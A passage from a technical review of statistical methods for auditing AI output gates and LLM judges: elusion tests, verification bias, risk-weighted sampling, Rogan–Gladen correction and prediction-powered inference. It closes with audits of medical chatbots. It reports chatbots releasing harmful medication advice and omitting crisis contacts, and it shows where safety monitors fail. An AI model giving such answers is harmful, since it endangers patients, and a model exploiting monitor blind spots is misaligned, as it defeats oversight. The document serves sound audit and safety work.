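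The point estimate is also biased. In one of Webber's examples, a search finds 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, so its recall is 25%. If reviewers sample 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, the estimated recall averages 31% over repeated samples, which understates how much the search missed. In the running example, the bias lowers the estimated miss rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, but it grows as the released sample shrinks.

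Webber adds that people who evaluate their own search have a perverse incentive to keep the sample small if they report only a point estimate. An operator who read 100 releases would probably find no violations and could report a miss rate of zero. Reporting an interval removes most of that incentive.

### The elusion test in legal document review

A gate's residual violation rate has a counterpart in US litigation called the elusion rate. Each side has to hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and keyword searches or trained software set most of the collection aside unread. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents, and the elusion rate is the share that turns out to be relevant. Lawyers have argued for years about how much such a sample can prove.

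Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) describes *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, in which Judge Iain Johnston ordered an elusion test of a keyword search the parties had agreed on. The sample had to give a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Like the 5-point margin discussed earlier, this one is of little use for rare items. The law firm also warns that the same elusion rate may be reassuring in one case but point to a poor search in another, where relevant documents are scarce.

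Supporters value the test mainly because it is practical. ACEDS, an association for e-discovery specialists, explains in its article on sample sizes that when relevant documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection must be very large to give a useful estimate of recall. An elusion test requires much less reading. The law firm Sidley reports that a court-appointed special master called elusion testing "a standard quality assurance practice" that can help show that a search was reasonable.

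The critics object only to claims about recall that rest solely on a sample of the discarded documents, not to the sampling itself. Grossman and Cormack (2020) give an extreme example of Levine's warning about low elusion rates in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a review that marks every document irrelevant still has an elusion rate of only 1%. Like the court protocols in the previous section, Grossman and Cormack call for a blind review of included and excluded documents mixed together.

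Lawyers who rely on an elusion test often calculate recall, but they use the original review's count of relevant documents without checking it. Douglas Forrest works through the consequences in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, using the example of a collection of five million documents in which human reviewers have read one million and software has set aside the rest.

| Group | Documents | Relevant in validation sample | Estimated relevant |
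|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers coded relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers coded irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Software set aside unread | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

The elusion-only calculation divides 250,000 by 250,000 + 80,000 and gives a recall of 76%. Sampling all three groups gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. Almost all of the drop comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers had coded irrelevant, which an elusion test does not sample.

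Both mistakes are possible in a gate audit. An auditor who counted all 4,540 rejections as caught violations would report a miss rate of 8% instead of 19%. If human moderators can overturn the gate's rejections, some violations will reach users that way. An audit that samples only the texts the gate passed will miss these violations, so overturned rejections belong on the list of released outputs.

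A study by the law firm Redgrave measured the difference on real documents. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the study used 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioids, and that 24 reviewers using conventional software found 64% of the relevant ones. The ACEDS article adds that the same software had reported 100% recall, because its elusion sample contained no relevant documents. The sample accurately represented the discard pile, but the reviewers had lost relevant documents by coding them as irrelevant. The article also cites a 2024 study, co-written by Grossman and Cormack, in which elusion-based estimates exceeded those from a full stratified sample by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons.

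Both sides have a stake in which test is used. Forrest works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs, who usually want more documents, while the defendants who propose elusion-only tests have to pay for any extra review. But the arithmetic is the same whoever presents it, and the courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing cases ordered samples from all three groups.

### Verification bias

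An audit that samples rejected candidates more heavily than releases can produce a badly wrong miss rate if the auditor doesn't correct for the difference in sampling. In the running example, reviewers saw 149 violations, 8 of which the gate had passed. Dividing 8 by 149 gives a miss rate of 5.4%, less than a third of the true figure, because reviewers read about one in 11 of the rejected candidates but only one in 48 of the releases.

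Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often order a biopsy for patients who test positive on a screening test, but not for most patients who test negative. A study that includes only biopsied patients therefore counts many of the cancers the test caught but few of those it missed, which makes the test's sensitivity look too high. Its specificity looks too low because most healthy patients who tested negative are left out.

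The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, estimates the share of ill patients separately among those who tested positive and those who tested negative. It then weights each share by how common that test result was among everyone tested. For a gate:

**sensitivity = (g × v) / (g × v + (1 − g) × r)**

Here g is the gate failure rate, v is the share of violations among rejected candidates, and r is the share among releases. Using the audit's figures, the share of violations that the gate catches is 0.0454 × 0.3525 / (0.0454 × 0.3525 + 0.9546 × 0.004) = 81%. This equals one minus the miss rate calculated earlier, because scaling each sample up to its group has the same effect as the correction.

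| Rate | From raw sample counts | After weighting | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 94.6% | 80.7% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 5.4% | 19.3% | 20% |
| Specificity | 88.5% | 97.0% | 97% |
| False rejection rate | 11.5% | 3.0% | 3% |

The correction assumes that, among texts with the same verdict, violations are no more likely to be reviewed than acceptable texts. Random sampling guarantees this, but reviewing texts because of complaints does not. Suppose the auditor adds the 30 texts from complaints in the earlier example, 12 of them violations, to the 2,000 random texts. The combined sample has 20 violations in 2,030 texts, which scales up to an estimated 940 missed violations and a miss rate of 37%. The auditor should instead treat the texts from complaints as a separate group that reviewers have read in full, and add its 12 violations without scaling them up. Scaling up only the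 random sample gives a miss rate of about 20%.

### TensorBound: four misses in 600 exclusions

Li, Sha and Chen (2026), in *TensorBound*, carried out this kind of audit on an LLM that screened public bug reports and security records. The LLM was looking for faults in the software that runs AI models, specifically those in which a program loses track of which data a region of memory holds. It screened 7,509 records, kept 780 and excluded 6,729. Two people then independently read 600 randomly chosen exclusions without seeing the LLM's decisions, and found 4 that described such a fault.

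Scaling up gives 6,729 × 4 / 600, or about 45 missed records. An exact interval that allows for the finite list runs from 14 to 111, and the Wilson formula gives 17 to 114. The full review of the 780 kept records confirmed 264 faults, so the estimated recall is 264 / (264 + 45) = 85%, and the estimated miss rate is 15%. Because the 264 is a full count, Li and colleagues could put 14 and 111 straight into the recall formula in place of 45, which gives a recall between 70% and 95%.

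They drew the 600 records as three separate samples of 200, which shows how unstable a smaller audit would have been.

| Sample | Faults found | Estimated missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Second 200 | 3 | 101 | 72% |
| Third 200 | 1 | 34 | 89% |
| All 600 | 4 | 45 | 85% |

Li and colleagues also wanted the audit to show that at least 95% of the exclusions were correct. This allowed up to 21 faults in the sample, so the audit passed easily with 4. But this test limits the elusion rate, not the miss rate. If exactly 95% of the exclusions had been correct, the screen would have missed about 336 faults, more than the 264 it found, and its recall would have been 44%. The estimated recall of 85% is much better evidence that the screen worked than the test result.

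The two reviewers initially disagreed on 8 of the 600 records, twice as many as they finally counted as faults. If they had settled two of those disagreements the other way, the estimated recall would have been 80%. The public release does not include the individual decisions, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but not the labels.

### The Texas crash reports: a model reads the exclusions first

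Human readers alone cannot measure extremely rare misses. In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) searched 5,018,079 police narratives of Texas car crashes for mentions of pregnancy. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 narratives, and a model called Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, confirmed 5,333 of them. The keywords had missed about 3 pregnancies in every 100,000 unflagged narratives. A random sample of 600 unflagged narratives, like the one in TensorBound, would have contained no missed pregnancies 98% of the time.

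Rafe and Das therefore had Jev read 499,306 randomly chosen unflagged narratives. It marked 45 as mentioning a pregnancy. Human coders, who did not see Jev's probabilities, ruled on 42 of these and confirmed 14. The estimated number of misses in the whole state is:

**5,011,239 unflagged × (45 / 499,306) × (14 / 42) = 151**

The paper puts the keyword screen's misses at roughly 148 and its recall at 97.3%. With only 14 confirmed cases, sampling error alone makes any number of misses from about 80 to 250 plausible.

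The formula corrects for Jev's false alarms but has no term for pregnancies that both the keywords and Jev missed. Rafe and Das looked for these where they seemed most likely. Coders read 1,446 narratives that Jev had not marked, including all 546 with a probability of 0.10 or more, and found no pregnancies, though they could not settle one case. At 95% confidence, there are at most about 133 further misses statewide among the unmarked narratives to which Jev assigned any probability of pregnancy.

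A far larger group of 456,920 narratives had the lowest probability Jev can output. Reading a random sample could not rule out misses there. Even if 3,000 sampled narratives contained no misses, the upper bound on the share of misses would be 0.1%, or about 4,600 narratives statewide, nearly as many as the study counted in total. Rafe and Das instead searched the group for 27 other terms, such as "prenatal" and "midwife". Two narratives matched, and neither described a pregnancy. They also calculated that if Jev found only half of the pregnancies the keywords missed, the number of misses would double to 296 and the screen's recall would still be about 95%.

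An operator could copy this design by having a second judge read all released texts and people confirm its flags. In the earlier example of correlated judges, the second judge catches only 87 of the 400 violations the gate missed, so this method would put the gate's miss rate at 5% instead of 20%. Shared blind spots are probably less of a problem in the Texas study, because a keyword list fails on unusual wording that a language model can often understand. At a residual rate near 0.4%, it is also practical for an auditor to have people read a random sample directly.

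## Combining judge verdicts with human labels when violations are rare

In the running example, a random sample of 3,000 released texts contains only about 13 violations, so chance can move the estimated residual rate by half its value. To improve the estimate without reading more texts, the auditor can sample risky texts more often and reweight the results, correct a judge's reported rate for the judge's known errors, or use a judge's verdicts on unread texts to adjust the human estimate. Each method requires an assumption that simple random sampling does not.

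### Sampling in proportion to risk

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for over a year. Each day, it gives every viewed item a weight:

**weight = views × (risk score + small floor)**

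The risk score comes from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median. An item's probability of being drawn is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. To draw the sample in one pass, the system generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, calculates −log(U) / weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results.

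A sample drawn this way contains too many risky items, so each one counts in inverse proportion to its draw probability. The formula is called the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator:

**violation rate = sum of (views × label / draw probability) / sum of (views / draw probability)**

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over the sampled items. Strictly, the formula is for sampling with replacement, but this makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the list.

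In a gate audit, each text usually goes to one user, so the sampling weights don't need view counts. The releases were split earlier into 5,000 medication texts and 90,460 others. If each medication text scores 0.10 and each of the others scores 0.01, including the floor, the weights add up to 1,404.6. Each draw then picks a given medication text with probability 0.10 / 1,404.6 and a given text from the others with probability 0.01 / 1,404.6.

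| | Medication texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 5,000 | 90,460 |
| Violations among them | 300 | 100 |
| Expected draws out of 3,000 | 1,068 | 1,932 |
| Expected violations in the sample | 64 | 2 |
| Relative weight of each text in the estimate | 1 | 10 |

The estimated residual rate is (64 × 1 + 2 × 10) / (1,068 × 1 + 1,932 × 10) = 0.41%, while 2.2% of the sampled texts are violations. The standard error is 0.082 percentage points, compared with 0.118 for a simple random sample of the same size. Reviewers would have to read about 6,200 randomly chosen texts to get a standard error as low as 0.082 points.

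Pinterest's dashboards also report an effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more uneven. With a = views / draw probability for each sampled item, it is:

**effective sample size = (sum of a)² / sum of a²**

In the example, the effective sample size is about 2,140, which wrongly suggests that the weighting made the estimate worse. The measure depends only on the weights, not on how many violations the sample contains. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate in a simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63% while the effective sample size hardly changed. They therefore also monitor the number of violations found.

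Risk weighting raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. Stronger weighting can make the estimate less precise. In the simulation, where about 0.5% of items were violations, weighting by the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Weighting by the fourth power of the score raised the share of violations to a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with tiny draw probabilities dominated each estimate.

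### Why every release needs a chance of selection

The floor in Pinterest's weight gives items with a risk score of zero some chance of selection. Without it, the sample would contain no information about them. If the 90,460 other texts in the example all score zero and there is no floor, the ratio estimator gives 6%, which is the violation rate among medication texts only. If the auditor divides by the known total of 95,460 releases instead, the estimate is 0.31%, which leaves out the 100 violations among the other texts no matter how many items are drawn.

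A floor that is too small causes almost the same problem. If the other texts have a weight of 0.0001, a sample of 3,000 includes about 53 of them, and each counts as much as 1,000 medication texts. About 94% of such audits would find no violation among these texts and report a rate of about 0.3%. Most of the rest would find one and report about 2%. The average over many audits is close to the true rate, but almost every individual audit gives a misleading estimate.

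As in a stratified sample, inaccurate scores do not bias the estimate as long as the auditor knows each text's probability of being drawn. But violations that the gate cannot detect will have low scores, so the minimum probability should be high enough for reviewers to read a reasonable number of low-scoring texts.

### When an LLM supplies the labels

Pinterest's labels come from an LLM instead of human reviewers, which lets the system process more than a million items a day. Reweighting corrects for how the system chose the items but not for wrong labels. If 0.1% of views go to violations, and the LLM catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the measured positives are false. The measured prevalence would be 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, however large the sample.

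Pinterest checks the LLM against the majority vote of three human reviewers before launching a measurement, and afterwards has people review a random part of each day's sample. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but Dobi and colleagues recommend correcting it once the LLM's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. An operator auditing a few thousand texts can avoid the LLM's false positives by using risk scores to choose the texts and having people label them.

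### Correcting a judge's reported rate

The correction that Pinterest uses comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. A judge flags some violations correctly and some acceptable texts wrongly, so the share it flags is:

**flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)**

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

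**prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

For the first gate in the running example, the flag rate is the gate failure rate, 4.54%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the corrected prevalence (the true share of violations among candidates) is 0.0154 / 0.77 = 2%. The formula from the first section, prevalence × miss rate / (1 − gate failure rate), then gives a residual rate of 0.42% if the system drops rejected candidates instead of regenerating them.

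The correction is most useful between audits. Suppose the gate failure rate rises to 6.08% the next quarter and nobody has labelled any new texts. If the gate's error rates have not changed, the corrected prevalence is 0.0308 / 0.77 = 4%, and the residual rate has doubled to 0.85%.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a collection of texts with both human labels and judge verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With violations as the positive class, the calculation is:

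1. Add one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each (1.92) to the counts behind the flag rate.
2. Recalculate the prevalence p from the adjusted rates.
3. Calculate the standard error, where f is the flag rate among n texts, Se the sensitivity on V violations and Sp the specificity on A acceptable texts, with the added counts included throughout:

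**√(f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/A + p² × Se(1 − Se)/V) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

4. Shift p by 2 × 1.96² × (p × Se(1 − Se)/V − (1 − p) × Sp(1 − Sp)/A), then extend the interval by 1.96 standard errors on either side, cutting it off at 0 and 1.

Suppose the calibration set holds 200 violations, of which the gate rejected 160, and 1,000 acceptable texts, of which it passed 970. The 95% interval for prevalence runs from 0.5% to 3.3%. About 98% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, so labelling more violations would barely narrow the interval. With 10,000 acceptable texts, it would run from 1.5% to 2.5%.

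If the miss rate is fixed at 20%, the interval from the smaller calibration set gives a residual rate between 0.10% and 0.69%, and uncertainty about the miss rate widens that range. An auditor who read 1,200 random releases and found 5 violations would get an interval of 0.18% to 0.97% without assuming anything about the gate's errors. The correction saves little work unless the auditor can reuse the calibration set.

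*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also derives when a fixed number of human labels is better used to calibrate a judge than to estimate the rate directly. At a prevalence of 2%, calibration is better only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity, assumed equal, are above about 98.1%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. At a prevalence of 0.42%, they must be above about 99.6%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two model answers, met the condition at any prevalence. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

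### Where the correction fails

When violations are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the correction has to subtract them almost exactly. The next table corrects the same gate failure rate of 4.54% using slightly different specificities, with sensitivity fixed at 0.80.

| Specificity used | Corrected prevalence | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.26% | 0.68% |
| 0.97 (true value) | 2.00% | 0.42% |
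| 0.96 | 0.71% | 0.15% |
| 0.95 | below zero | none |

An error in the estimated specificity distorts the corrected prevalence more as sensitivity plus specificity approaches one, because the formula divides by their sum minus one. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.80, which flags 20.2% of candidates when 2% are violations. If the auditor overestimates its specificity by one percentage point, the corrected prevalence is 10.9% instead of 2%. When the sum is one, the judge flags violations and acceptable texts at the same rate, so its overall flag rate doesn't depend on prevalence.

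A gate that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, which also add up to one, so the formula gives 0 / 0. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues warn that true prevalence can't be estimated from the silent gate on their ordering agent. If the auditor uses error rates from elsewhere with a flag rate of zero, the estimate is zero or negative, however many violations got through.

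Error rates from another setting can also be wrong. In the earlier example of correlated judges, a second judge catches 60% of all violations but only 22% of those the gate missed. It flags 3.08% of releases. Using the 22% sensitivity gives the correct residual rate of 0.42%, but using 60% gives 0.14%.

The correction still works if prevalence differs between the calibration set and the texts under audit, provided that the judge's error rates on violations and on acceptable texts are the same in both. The same judge's error rates can differ if the mix of violations changes. Suppose it catches 90% of invented facts and 40% of omissions, and there are no other violations. Its sensitivity is 80% if a fifth of violations are omissions, but 65% if half are.

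In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator reuses one model's calibration data for another. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Two LLM judges read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels, so Fiedler could compare each model's estimated accuracy with its actual accuracy.

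Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on the biology questions. The table shows the estimated difference under each judge, with 95% intervals.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with Qwen's calibration data for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
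| Corrected with each model's own data | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The shared correction worsened an estimate that already had the wrong sign, and the resulting interval excluded zero. Mistral Large had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's rate to Gemma therefore counted many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, and the formula's small denominator enlarged the error. Calibrating separately for each model removed most of the bias but left intervals too wide to use.

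Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and their sum minus one for each model, with intervals. A large difference between models is a reason not to share calibration data, but a small one does not make sharing safe. On the maths questions, the interval for that difference included zero under both judges, yet shared calibration put Gemma 8.9 points behind under one judge and 5.7 under the other, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. An operator who shares calibration data when comparing two generators behind one gate runs the same risk.

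### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a random sample of the audited texts to measure how far the judge's average is from the human one, so it doesn't need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity:

**estimate = judge's average on all texts + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labelled sample**

Suppose the gate rejects 4.54% of all candidates. In a random sample of 3,000, it rejected 4.6% and reviewers found violations in 2.0%, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from the gate's overall rejection rate gives an estimated violation rate among all candidates of 4.54% − 2.6% = 1.94%. The estimate is slightly below the reviewers' 2.0% because the sample happened to contain a higher share of rejected texts than the full list.

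This adjustment has no effect when it is applied to released texts using the gate's own verdict. Every released text has the verdict "pass", or 0, so the judge's average is 0 and the difference between the human label and the verdict is just the human label. The estimate therefore equals the violation rate in the human-labeled sample. To improve on it, the auditor needs a value that varies among released texts, such as the gate's numerical score or a second judge's verdict.

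A poor second judge can make the estimate much less precise, because its false alarms add noise to the gap. A tuned version called PPI++ reduces this risk by giving the judge a weight:

**estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (judge's average on all texts − judge's average in the sample)**

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When the judge has evaluated a very large number of items, the best weight is the covariance between human labels and judge verdicts divided by the variance of the verdicts. With this weight, the variance of the combined estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the estimate from human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the labels and the verdicts.

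The table gives the standard errors of both versions, in percentage points, for 3,000 labelled releases. The last column gives the standard error if the auditor instead uses the judge's flags before sampling, with the Neyman allocation described earlier. The human sample alone has a standard error of 0.118 percentage points.

| Second judge | ρ² | PPI | PPI++ with the best weight | Stratified sample |
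|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 22% of missed violations, wrongly flags 3% | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.118 | 0.112 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 3% | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.115 | 0.089 |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.43 | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.077 |

In the first two rows, plain PPI nearly triples the error and PPI++ barely improves on the human sample alone. Only the judge with very few false alarms helps much. Stratifying works better in every row because it changes which texts people read, while PPI++ only adjusts the estimate afterwards. PPI++ is mainly useful when a second judge becomes available after reviewers have labelled a random sample.

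*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4. In its simulations, a test based on human labels alone needed at least 1.25 times as many labels to match PPI when ρ² was at least 0.4, but less than 1.25 times as many when ρ² was below about 0.2. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed, which reduce to the ordinary sample-size formulas when the judge is uninformative.

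The best weight is also unknown, and estimating it can add more error than the judge's verdicts remove. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that with n labels and normally distributed data, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between verdicts and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), or 0.018 for 3,000 labels. This threshold is probably too low for rare violations, because the sample in the table's first row would contain only two or three violations that the judge had flagged, and the estimated weight depends heavily on them.

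Using the same labels to choose the weight and to estimate the rate can also make the interval too narrow. In one test by Mani and colleagues with 20 labels, the interval contained the true value only 87% of the time, although the correlation was 0.81. They recommend splitting the labels in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two estimates.

A gate's numerical score may be more informative than a second judge's yes or no. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use the score without assuming that 0.02 means a 2% chance of a violation. The auditor estimates from the labelled sample how the violation rate changes with the score, applies this curve to every text, and corrects the result by the remaining difference between the curve's predictions and the human labels. This requires no extra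 judging, but it helps only if missed violations tend to have higher scores than acceptable texts.

The same paper proves that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when the labelled texts are a random sample of the audited ones. In its test on Chatbot Arena votes, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about three times as wide as PPI++ intervals. Its simulations cover prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they do not show how reliable the intervals are near 0.4%.

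Neither method is always better when conditions change. Suppose the gate rejected 4.54% of candidates last quarter, when 2% were violations, and now rejects 6.08%. An auditor who reuses last quarter's labels would get 3.54% from PPI, which subtracts the old 2.54-point gap, and the true violation rate of 4% from Rogan–Gladen. But if the gate's error rates change, Rogan–Gladen is wrong too, whereas PPI with fresh labels is not. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ with labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8.

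### Constraining the judge's error rates

With few human labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which estimates the violation rate, the judge's sensitivity and its false positive rate together. The method chooses the values that make the observed data most probable, using both the texts with human labels and the much larger set with only judge verdicts. It keeps the sensitivity and false positive rate within ranges calculated from the human labels.

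Each range is a 75% credible interval, which contains the error rate with 75% probability given the labels and a uniform prior. If a second judge flagged 8 of the 13 violations in a sample of releases, the method would restrict its sensitivity to between about 0.46 and 0.74. More labels give narrower ranges. Like PPI, the method gains nothing from a gate verdict that is the same for every release.

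The method introduces some bias to reduce random variation. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe model answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that do not divide texts into groups. A version that grouped texts by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. These figures correspond to reductions of up to about 5% and 16% in the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

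When violations are rare, the constraint on false positives matters most. The paper's analysis implies that at a residual rate of 0.42%, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate biases the estimate about 240 times as much as the same error in sensitivity. The analysis treats the error rates as fixed in advance and does not cover ranges calculated from the same labels. An auditor who must certify that a rate is below a limit should not rely on this method alone.

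### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the auditor can still decide which texts people read and whether the labels come from the period under audit.

| Situation | Suitable method | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| No useful score or second judge | Simple random or proportionally stratified sample | The list of releases is complete and the draw is random |
| A score is available before sampling | Risk-weighted or stratified sample | Every release has a known chance of selection above zero |
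| Reviewers have labelled a random sample, and a second judge or graded score covers all releases | PPI++ | The labels come from the releases under audit, and the score or verdict correlates well with them |
| The same, but with few labels | Constrained maximum likelihood, alongside the human-only estimate | The judge's true error rates lie in or near the allowed ranges |
| No new labels since the last audit | Rogan–Gladen | The judge's error rates have not changed, and their estimates are precise |

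For a published residual rate, a risk-weighted or stratified sample with human labels is usually the best choice, because a bad score does not bias the estimate. If the auditor cannot tell whether the score is good, proportional allocation is safer.

Labels from a risk-weighted audit can also serve as a calibration set, as long as each keeps its weight. Without the weights, texts with high scores would count too much, and the judge's false positive rate would probably look higher than it is. The operator can then track the corrected prevalence between audits. If it rises, or if the generator, the gate or the kinds of questions users ask have changed, the operator can run the next audit early.

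## What audits of filtered systems have found

In most of the audits published in 2026, people read only texts that an automated check had passed or only texts it had flagged, so few of these audits can be used to calculate a miss rate. Several of the audits come from health care, where clinicians supply the reference standard.

### When clinicians read what the check had passed

jAImes is a free chatbot that answers questions about Parkinson's disease for patients and carers in Germany. Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease*, studied all 2,035 conversations from its first 129 days. Once that period had ended, a language model that was not part of the chatbot read every conversation. It rated 1,803 of them good, 224 partially adequate and 8 inadequate. This triage came too late to block anything, but an auditor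 can treat its ratings like a gate's verdicts.

Two neurologists re-read 100 conversations drawn at random from the 1,803 and found critical errors in four (4%, 95% confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%). All four errors concerned medication. In one conversation, the chatbot inappropriately recommended memantine for Parkinson's dementia, and in another it mistook a levodopa preparation for selegiline.

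If 4% of all 1,803 good conversations had a critical error, that would be about 72 conversations, with an interval of about 28 to 177. The interval is wide because the neurologists only had time to review 100 conversations.

The 4% is a residual rate. Lange and colleagues call it a conditional false-negative rate within the good group, but their discussion also describes it as "an absolute miss rate of a few percent". Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of critical errors that the triage caught, which can be estimated only roughly from the study's other review route.

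That route started from 212 conversations that the triage model had recommended for human review. Adding those that had drawn negative feedback from users brought the total to 224. The study's first author received these and passed 45 on to the same two neurologists, who confirmed five critical events. Three involved users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, and in one of these the chatbot offered no crisis contacts.

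Lange and colleagues warn against adding the five events to the four, because they come from different sampling frames. Each of the four represents about 18 good conversations, while each of the five represents only one conversation. Scaling up the four does not fully solve the problem. The neurologists confirmed critical events in 2.2% of the 224 conversations on the flagged route and in 4% of the sampled good ones, the reverse of what a useful triage should produce. With so few events, this could be chance, or it could be because the neurologists read every sampled good conversation but only a fifth of those on the flagged route.

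The two routes also left at least eight conversations without a human reader. The triage model rated 232 conversations below good, which excluded them from the random sample, but only 224 conversations of any rating entered the flagged route. If the figures are taken at face value despite these problems, the triage missed 72 of 77 critical errors, or 94%.

Lange and colleagues do not say in the article whether the neurologists knew the triage ratings. Hiding the individual ratings would have achieved little, because the whole sample came from the good group and anyone who knew that knew every rating. Only one neurologist read each conversation unless that reader marked it as borderline, so the audit cannot show how many errors a single reader missed. Both neurologists were independent of the developer and of the foundation that runs the chatbot.

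An emergency physician found a higher rate of problems in texts that a rule-based gate had allowed. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, built the gate from 15 fixed rules. One rule bars treatment recommendations in messages to patients, and another blocks any tool call that uses the wrong patient's record. When a draft broke a rule, the gate could ask the model to repair it. If the repair failed, the user received a fixed message advising them to consult a healthcare provider.

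Wu and colleagues ran the gate on answers by Llama 3.1 70B to 2,935 scenarios built from patient records at three hospital sites. The gate allowed 98% of the outputs, and the violation rate in the text users would have seen, as measured automatically, was 0.0%. The physician then rated 50 of the final texts without knowing the gate's verdicts. Of the 30 that the gate had allowed, the physician judged 5 potentially harmful (17%, 95% interval 7% to 34%), two of them at the highest level of severity.

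The harmful texts contained clinical reasoning errors, such as a misread laboratory result and a missed acute neurological problem. The gate's rules do not cover such errors, so the 0.0% and 17% residual rates use different definitions of a violation. An operator who published only the 0.0% would be reporting how well the gate enforces its own rules.

In the physician's other 20 texts, the gate had intercepted the answer, and the physician saw only the replacement message. None of these messages seemed harmful, though all 20 lacked critical information. Because nobody rated the withheld drafts, the study cannot provide a miss rate or a false rejection rate for clinical harm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not allow them to compare the gate's verdicts with the physician's.

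The gate still appears to have let through far more potentially harmful texts than it withheld. If the 30 allowed texts that the physician rated were typical, about 480 of the roughly 2,880 allowed texts would be potentially harmful, and the gate withheld only about 59 answers. It also repaired some drafts before releasing them, and the physician did not rate the original versions of those drafts either.

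In smaller tests by Wu and colleagues, a gate achieved a low violation rate for one model by withholding most of its outputs. On 200 synthetic scenarios, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B had an automated violation rate of 3.0%, but the gate allowed only 21.5% of its outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0.0% with 99.5% allowed. The denominator of these rates includes the fixed messages that replaced withheld outputs, so a gate that replaced every output could also score 0.0%.

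### When clinicians read only what a judge had flagged

Ash is a mental health chatbot with two safeguards for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot should offer crisis resources such as a hotline, and a separate safety classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with similar resources. A failure is a session in which a user at risk receives neither.

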